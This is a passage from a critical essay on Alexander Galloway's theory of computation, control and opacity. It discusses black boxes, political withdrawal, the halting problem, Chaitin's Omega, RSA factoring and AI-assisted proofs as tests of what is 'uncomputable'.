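*Truckstops on the Information Superhighway* makes a related objection. It argues that media scholars misread Baran's drawings as a history in which centralised networks gave way to distributed ones, and then use the shape of the network to explain the spread of power. Galloway partly avoids this criticism because his argument is about technical rules as well as shape. But if the actual internet has important centres, an account of control without a centre is incomplete.

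### Two kinds of black box

With the black box, Galloway moves his argument from the network to its individual points. He set out the fullest version in a 2011 essay on black boxes and black blocs, the groups of protesters who dress alike in black to stay anonymous. He distinguishes the cipher, a sealed object whose hidden contents somebody might decode, from the function, which people know only as a relation between inputs and outputs. His example is a laptop, which is a cipher when closed and a function when open, with keys and menus that let the user do certain things while the workings stay hidden.

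The essay retells a problem that the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch heard at a meeting in Princeton in the winter of 1943–44. The Allies have supposedly captured two German devices whose purpose nobody knows. The first explodes when opened, so to study the second safely, the investigators have to leave it shut, feed it inputs and watch what comes out. Galloway thinks this approach later spread from enemy equipment to people. A call-centre worker, for instance, is treated as a function that turns incoming calls into completed ones.

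He explains the change by reversing an image from Marx, who wrote of a "rational kernel" inside a "mystical shell". Galloway applies the phrase to the commodity, although in *Capital* Marx used it about Hegel's dialectic. It still suits Marx's account of the commodity, in which a coat's price looks like a property of the coat until analysis uncovers the labour and social relations behind it. With a computer, Galloway says, the shell is rational and the kernel is mystical. The buttons are clearly labelled and work as labelled, but the user cannot read what lies beneath them. Appadurai finds the same reversal in *Uncomputable* and calls it brilliant.

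If Galloway is right, critics can no longer rely on exposing what lies behind appearances. A function has no secret meaning to decode, so they must instead program it to do something else. But the inside of a computer is mysterious only to some people. Programmers wrote the code libraries, and other programmers can read them if the owners allow it. Galloway himself looked inside a set of rules and learned something from it when he reconstructed Debord's game. In many cases, then, the obstacle is secrecy or lack of training, which politics could change, rather than a new kind of object that nobody can interpret.

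### Opacity and withdrawal

In liberal politics, dissenters are supposed to state their grievances, argue in public and win recognition. Tiqqun argue against Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who based democracy on open discussion. In a cybernetic society, they argue, faith in communication ends up serving control. They say much the same of transparency, which they regard as a demand that information circulate perfectly. When protesters publish their demands, the authorities learn who is angry and what concession might quiet them.

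Opposing the network with another network may not help either. Tail of Time's *Networks in critical terms for media studies by Alexander Galloway* (2013) quotes him describing grassroots organisations and guerrilla movements as "formally within" the network mode, since they are networks too. In the 2011 essay he therefore turns to groups that refuse to communicate. Students who occupied buildings at the New School in New York announced that they had no demands. They did not want representation or a say in decisions, so the authorities had nothing to negotiate over. Galloway expects politics to be increasingly about who is visible and who can stay unreadable.

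Galloway moves too quickly from the claim that a system carries a message to the claim that it neutralises it. An email system carries a union's strike threat as easily as an advertisement, but the threat can still raise wages. A group without demands also has trouble saying when it has won. In Debord's game, a unit that loses communication is helpless, which suggests another difficulty. People who go offline need some other way to get food, money and news. Galloway acknowledges that being offline already carries "an extreme burden of invisibility", but he doesn't explain how choosing invisibility would avoid it.

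In Stunlaw's *Black Boxes, Black Blocs and the paradigm of availability* (2012), the media theorist David Berry objects that a group that hides itself and makes no demands also puts itself beyond challenge. He wants black boxes to become glass boxes and black blocs to become democratic "glass blocs". He is right that a movement seeking public power owes the public an account of itself. But disclosure is more dangerous for a masked protester, who may go to prison if identified, than for a company, which may lose an advantage by revealing how its software works. It is reasonable to ask for more openness from whoever has more power.

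Berry also complains that the essay never explains its politics. Galloway ends by declining to side with either the obscure or the transparent, and calls the black box and black bloc "the purest form of love". This spares him from having to defend a programme, but it gives readers who agree with him little idea of what to do.

### The reviewers' objections

Thomas Dekeyser (2022), the geographer who found parts of the book too conventional, thinks it gets to the politics promised in its subtitle too late. Terms such as unreadability and subtraction appear near the end, though they could have shaped the case studies from the start. He also objects that Galloway goes through the whole match between Debord and Becker-Ho without returning to the limits of computation. Dekeyser reports Galloway's defence that he wants to dwell in the archive without resolving it into a system, but this excuses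 only the loose structure and doesn't make up for the missing argument.

The 2009 essay contains a better answer to the complaint about the match. Debord could invent an algorithm and exploit its patterns but couldn't carry it out without mistakes, and Galloway concludes that Debord was "never truly a machine". This connects the game to computation and its failures, but it doesn't lead to withdrawal, because a player who breaks a rule by accident isn't refusing to play.

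Appadurai's broader objection is that Galloway doesn't explain why computation took over. Galloway presents computation and its opposite as developing together since ancient Greece, and then describes a present in which computation dominates. Appadurai suspects the explanation involves global finance and the spread of electricity, which Galloway can't examine because he stays almost entirely within Europe and the United States.

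Galloway's texts partly answer this. The cybernetic hypothesis places the change in the military research of the Second World War and the decades after it. In the 2011 essay, Galloway also links black boxes to a new mode of production. He mentions the maquiladoras, the export factories of northern Mexico, but only to say that such hidden workplaces still exist, before returning to the consumer and the interface. Military funding can explain where the techniques came from, but to explain why banks, factories and governments elsewhere adopted them, Galloway would need evidence about who paid for them and who profited. Appadurai doesn't supply that evidence either, and he calls his own explanation only "plausible".

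## What is the uncomputable, and does it limit machine intelligence?

Galloway's politics of withdrawal assumes that some things stay outside computation. In a blog post on what he calls the "uncomputer", he describes four kinds of thing that might. The first is life and feeling, including intuition and aesthetic experience, which discrete symbols do not capture. The second is paradox within reason, where logic proves that no procedure can solve certain problems. The third is practical limits, where a procedure exists but would take too long. The fourth, which he takes from the media theorist Luciana Parisi, is indeterminacy, meaning chance, noise and patternless data. Dekeyser finds the first three in *Uncomputable*.

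The post doesn't use any of the four senses of "uncomputable" to argue that machine intelligence is limited. A reader might, but the senses support different conclusions, and only paradox within reason leads to the strict mathematical sense.

### The halting problem

Galloway's examples of such paradoxes include Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and Alan Turing's result of 1936. Turing's result is about computation directly. A program that counts down from ten eventually stops, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number runs forever. The halting problem is to tell which will happen, for any program and any input. Turing showed that no procedure can do this in every case. A common modern version of the proof has four steps:

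1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect tester, H. Given the text of any program and an input, H always finishes and correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D first runs H to find out what P would do with its own text as the input.
3. D then does the opposite. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
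4. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "stops" for this case, D loops, so H is wrong. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops, so H is wrong again.

A perfect tester therefore can't exist, even on faster hardware, because the argument doesn't depend on speed or memory. But an imperfect tester could run a program for an hour, output "stops" if the program stops and "don't know" if it doesn't, and never be wrong.

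Galloway thinks limits define twentieth-century computation more than its capacities do. Turing's paper only partly supports this view, because it also describes a universal machine that can carry out any other machine's instructions. Every computer that loads a new program relies on that capacity.

### π and Chaitin's number

In his chapter of *Digital Theory*, Galloway argues that the properly digital answer to "What is the value of π?" is "I don't know", since no ratio of whole numbers equals π. Somebody thinking in the analog way would draw a circle and point at it. This makes π sound uncomputable, but, as with √2, a short program can print its digits. It can use this formula:

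π = 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …)

The running totals are 4, 2.67, 3.47, 2.90 and so on, alternately above and below π. Whenever two neighbouring totals begin with the same digits, the program can print those digits. The seventh and eighth totals, 3.28 and 3.02, both begin with 3, so the program can print the 3. The method never gets stuck because π is irrational. If π were exactly 3.2, the totals might alternate forever between beginning with 3.1 and beginning with 3.2.

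*Warren Sack reviews The Digital and Its Discontents* (2025), a review of a book by Aden Evens, makes the similar point that a program that never terminates can represent an irrational number. Galloway's "I don't know" is therefore too modest. The program is a finite text in discrete symbols, and unlike the name "π", it can produce any digit of the number.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, whose work inspired Parisi, defined a number for which no such program exists. His definition uses a programming language whose programs are strings of 0s and 1s, and in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. The number, Ω, is the probability that tossing a coin for each digit, until the digits form a complete program, produces a program that stops. Any particular three-digit program has a 1/8 chance of being produced, so each one that stops adds 1/8 to Ω.

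Suppose someone knew that Ω began with 0.101 in binary, so it lay between 5/8 and 6/8. They could run more and more programs side by side, adding each program's share to a total when it stopped, until the total reached 5/8. Any three-digit program still running would then never stop, because adding another 1/8 would make the total too large. The first three digits of Ω would therefore settle the halting problem for every program of up to three digits, and the first thousand would settle it for every program of up to a thousand. A program that printed all the digits would solve the halting problem completely, which is impossible, so Ω is uncomputable, unlike π, which is also irrational but can be computed.

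### Do people escape the formal limits?

The halting proof applies to any AI system that runs on a digital computer. It limits intelligence only if intelligence requires the ability to tell whether any given program will halt, and people are intelligent without that ability.

Others have claimed that human thought escapes these limits, though Galloway's post doesn't. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that for any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic, a person can see the truth of a statement that the system can't prove. Gödel's theorem does supply such a statement, but its truth depends on the system being consistent, so a person who can't tell whether a complicated system is consistent can't tell whether the statement is true. A machine can also prove that if the system is consistent, the statement is true.

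To show that people aren't subject to these limits, someone would need to find a problem that people reliably solve and no step-by-step procedure can. Nobody has. If human thought is such a procedure, the halting proof applies to it too, but the proof doesn't establish whether human thought is one.

### Practical limits can move

Galloway's example of a practical limit is cryptography, where breaking a code might take until the sun burns out. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of undoing a multiplication. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but recovering the two primes from 3,233 is harder, and the difficulty grows quickly with the size of the number.

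RSA-896 is a challenge number with 896 binary digits, or 270 decimal digits. Trying every possible divisor up to its square root would require more than 10¹³⁴ divisions. At a billion billion divisions per second, that would take more than 10¹¹⁶ seconds, while the sun has about 10¹⁷ seconds left.

On 19 September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis factored RSA-896 with the help of Claude, his company's AI model. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two primes, each 135 digits long. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, calls this the second record in 16 days, but explains why 2,048-bit RSA numbers were still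 out of reach for ordinary computers.

Factoring RSA-896 was computable all along, and known methods are far faster than trying every divisor. The improved software and the available processors made it practical. A practical limit therefore always depends on the date, the budget and the method, so it can't support a permanent claim about what machines can't do.

Beliefs about practical limits can also be wrong. The 3SAT problem is to determine whether a list of conditions can all be met at once, where each condition is met if at least one of its three true-or-false options holds. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, reports that an OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time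 grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). For a thousand variables, that expression still has more than a hundred digits, so the algorithm matters much more for theory than for practice.

### Computing with chance

Galloway himself weakens the case that indeterminacy limits machine intelligence. In the same post he describes part of the history of computation as "the uncomputable being colonized by the computable". For instance, graphics programmers add random texture to 3D models and a kind of noise to smooth the edges in images. He also points to data-driven AI, which he thinks has shown that messy, contingent data is worth more than predictable symbols. Language models fit his description well, since they learn from text that people mostly wrote for other purposes and usually choose each next word partly by chance.

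Chance also differs from formal uncomputability. A program can't predict a fair coin toss, but it can record the result and use it. Ω involves no chance in that sense, because every digit has a definite value once the programming language is chosen. Sack notes that theorists disagree about whether the uncomputable and the contingent are the same thing, but these two examples suggest that they differ.

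The book that Sack reviews argues that the digital excludes contingency because everything in a computer can be reduced to bits. Sack replies that, by the same reasoning, English literature could be reduced to twenty-six letters. This is a good reply to any argument that a whole must be limited simply because its parts are simple.

### Intuition and the Unique Games proof

The first sense, life and feeling, is probably closest to what people mean when they doubt that a machine could think. It combines the claim that computers don't feel anything with the claim that they can't do the work people do by intuition. A recent mathematical proof is evidence about the second claim.

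Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is about systems of equations such as x − y = 1, in an arithmetic where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The equations x − y = 1, y − z = 2 and x − z = 3 can all be true at once. If the last one becomes x − z = 4, any two can be true but not all three. A consistent system is easy to solve, because choosing a value for one variable determines the values of those connected to it. This method fails when a few equations are inconsistent with the rest. The conjecture states that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

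In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof as one of 372 mathematical results. It came with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof since about 2009. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that she texted him that the proof felt like the work of somebody on psychedelics and much of it was unclear.

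Moshkovitz then spent weeks studying it with Khot, other colleagues, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Earlier attempts had used two known codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and had got stuck on the limitations of each. The AI found a tree-based code that avoids those limitations. In a talk abstract that Aaronson posted, Moshkovitz describes it as a new code construction, "Hadamard with a noise test", so it was recognisably related to the Hadamard Code.

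Mathematicians often credit intuition when someone finds a construction that specialists have missed for years. If intuition means the ability to find such constructions, a machine working with discrete symbols has shown it, at least in this field. If it means a felt sense of where the answer lies, the proof is no evidence either way, because Lean checks only whether the steps are valid. Even if computers feel nothing, that is no longer a reason to expect them to fail at original mathematics.

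The AI proof doesn't show that people couldn't have found one themselves. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat the Machines* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result as rumours of the AI proof spread.

### What Galloway says about AI

Galloway's complaints about AI are mostly about ownership. He told Woolbright in March 2023 that he was "pretty soured and grumpy" about it because the discussion left out labour and unpaid value. The training data, he said, is "all stolen". Ordinary people made it by putting things online over twenty years, poorly paid moderators cleaned it up, and companies such as Google and Microsoft couldn't have produced it themselves. People can at best recover a little of that value by using a chatbot. This complaint doesn't depend on machines being unintelligent. If anything,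 it gets stronger as the models become more capable, because the unpaid contribution is worth more.

He also predicted that AI would mostly produce a bland, middlebrow culture that most people would find extremely easy to spot. Everyday experience is a poor test of how easy it is to spot, because people remember the AI images they recognise and don't count the ones that fool them. A fair test would ask people to sort unlabelled pictures by origin. In the same interview he was hopeful about amateurs and thought they would use AI to make trashy, weird and often good things. If he is right about them, the blandness comes partly from how people use the tools.

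*Digital Theory* is less sympathetic to critics who rely on the body or on lived experience. Fazi and colleagues reject "analog chauvinism", the view that the world is really continuous and the digital is a kind of illusion on top of it. They call both the "antihype" position against AI and the constant appeal to embodiment a "theoretical cul-de-sac". They think this approach doesn't take the formal and rational side of the digital seriously enough to counter the digital's dangers under capitalism, and that seeking refuge in poetry or nature won't save us. This is awkward for Galloway, a co-author, because his post on the uncomputer lists poetry, mysticism and romanticism among the things computation leaves out. He can still hold both views if he thinks these things are real but offer no protection.

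Galloway still rejects Fazi's view that all thinking is digital. Even if he is right, a machine might match the results of analog thinking without thinking in an analog way. Similarly, a digital recording contains no continuous wave, yet it can reproduce a sound closely enough that listeners can't tell the difference.

Galloway also says that, as a programmer, he has never seen a "dialectical data type". Dialectics works through contradictions, while digital systems don't allow them. But the rules a machine follows don't restrict what its symbols can describe, so a word processor can store an essay that contradicts itself.

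Galloway's most direct claim about the limits of AI is that digital data produces meaning only through a circuit with something nondigital. He draws this from Marx, who argued that money can't grow by itself but has to buy labour, which produces goods that sell for more than they cost. Galloway prefers this explanation to Silicon Valley's, which he says is that data produces meaning when averages are calculated at great scale.

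This plausibly describes how AI systems get their meanings, since people write the training text and read the output, but it doesn't limit what the whole circuit can produce. "Averages" is also a poor description of a system that found a code no mathematician had thought of.

### Appadurai's objections

Appadurai's contrast between computation and calculation looks mistaken, but the point behind it, that an algorithm is only a recipe, is useful. Cooking, sailing and weaving don't fall outside computation just because they involve hands and experience. It depends on which parts of them follow a recipe.

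Appadurai also objects that Galloway divides the world into the computable and its "Other", which repeats the binary form of what he wants to criticise. Appadurai thinks a better critique would be more "rhizomatic", Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari's term for something that spreads from many points without a main stem, like a root network.

Every program either stops or doesn't, so the halting problem requires a two-way division. But Appadurai's objection to such a division is fair when applied to Galloway's wider category. Nobody could factor RSA-896 in practice until September 2026, while no future hardware will let a program print all the digits of Ω. Calling both "uncomputable" makes it harder to tell which of today's limits machines might overcome.
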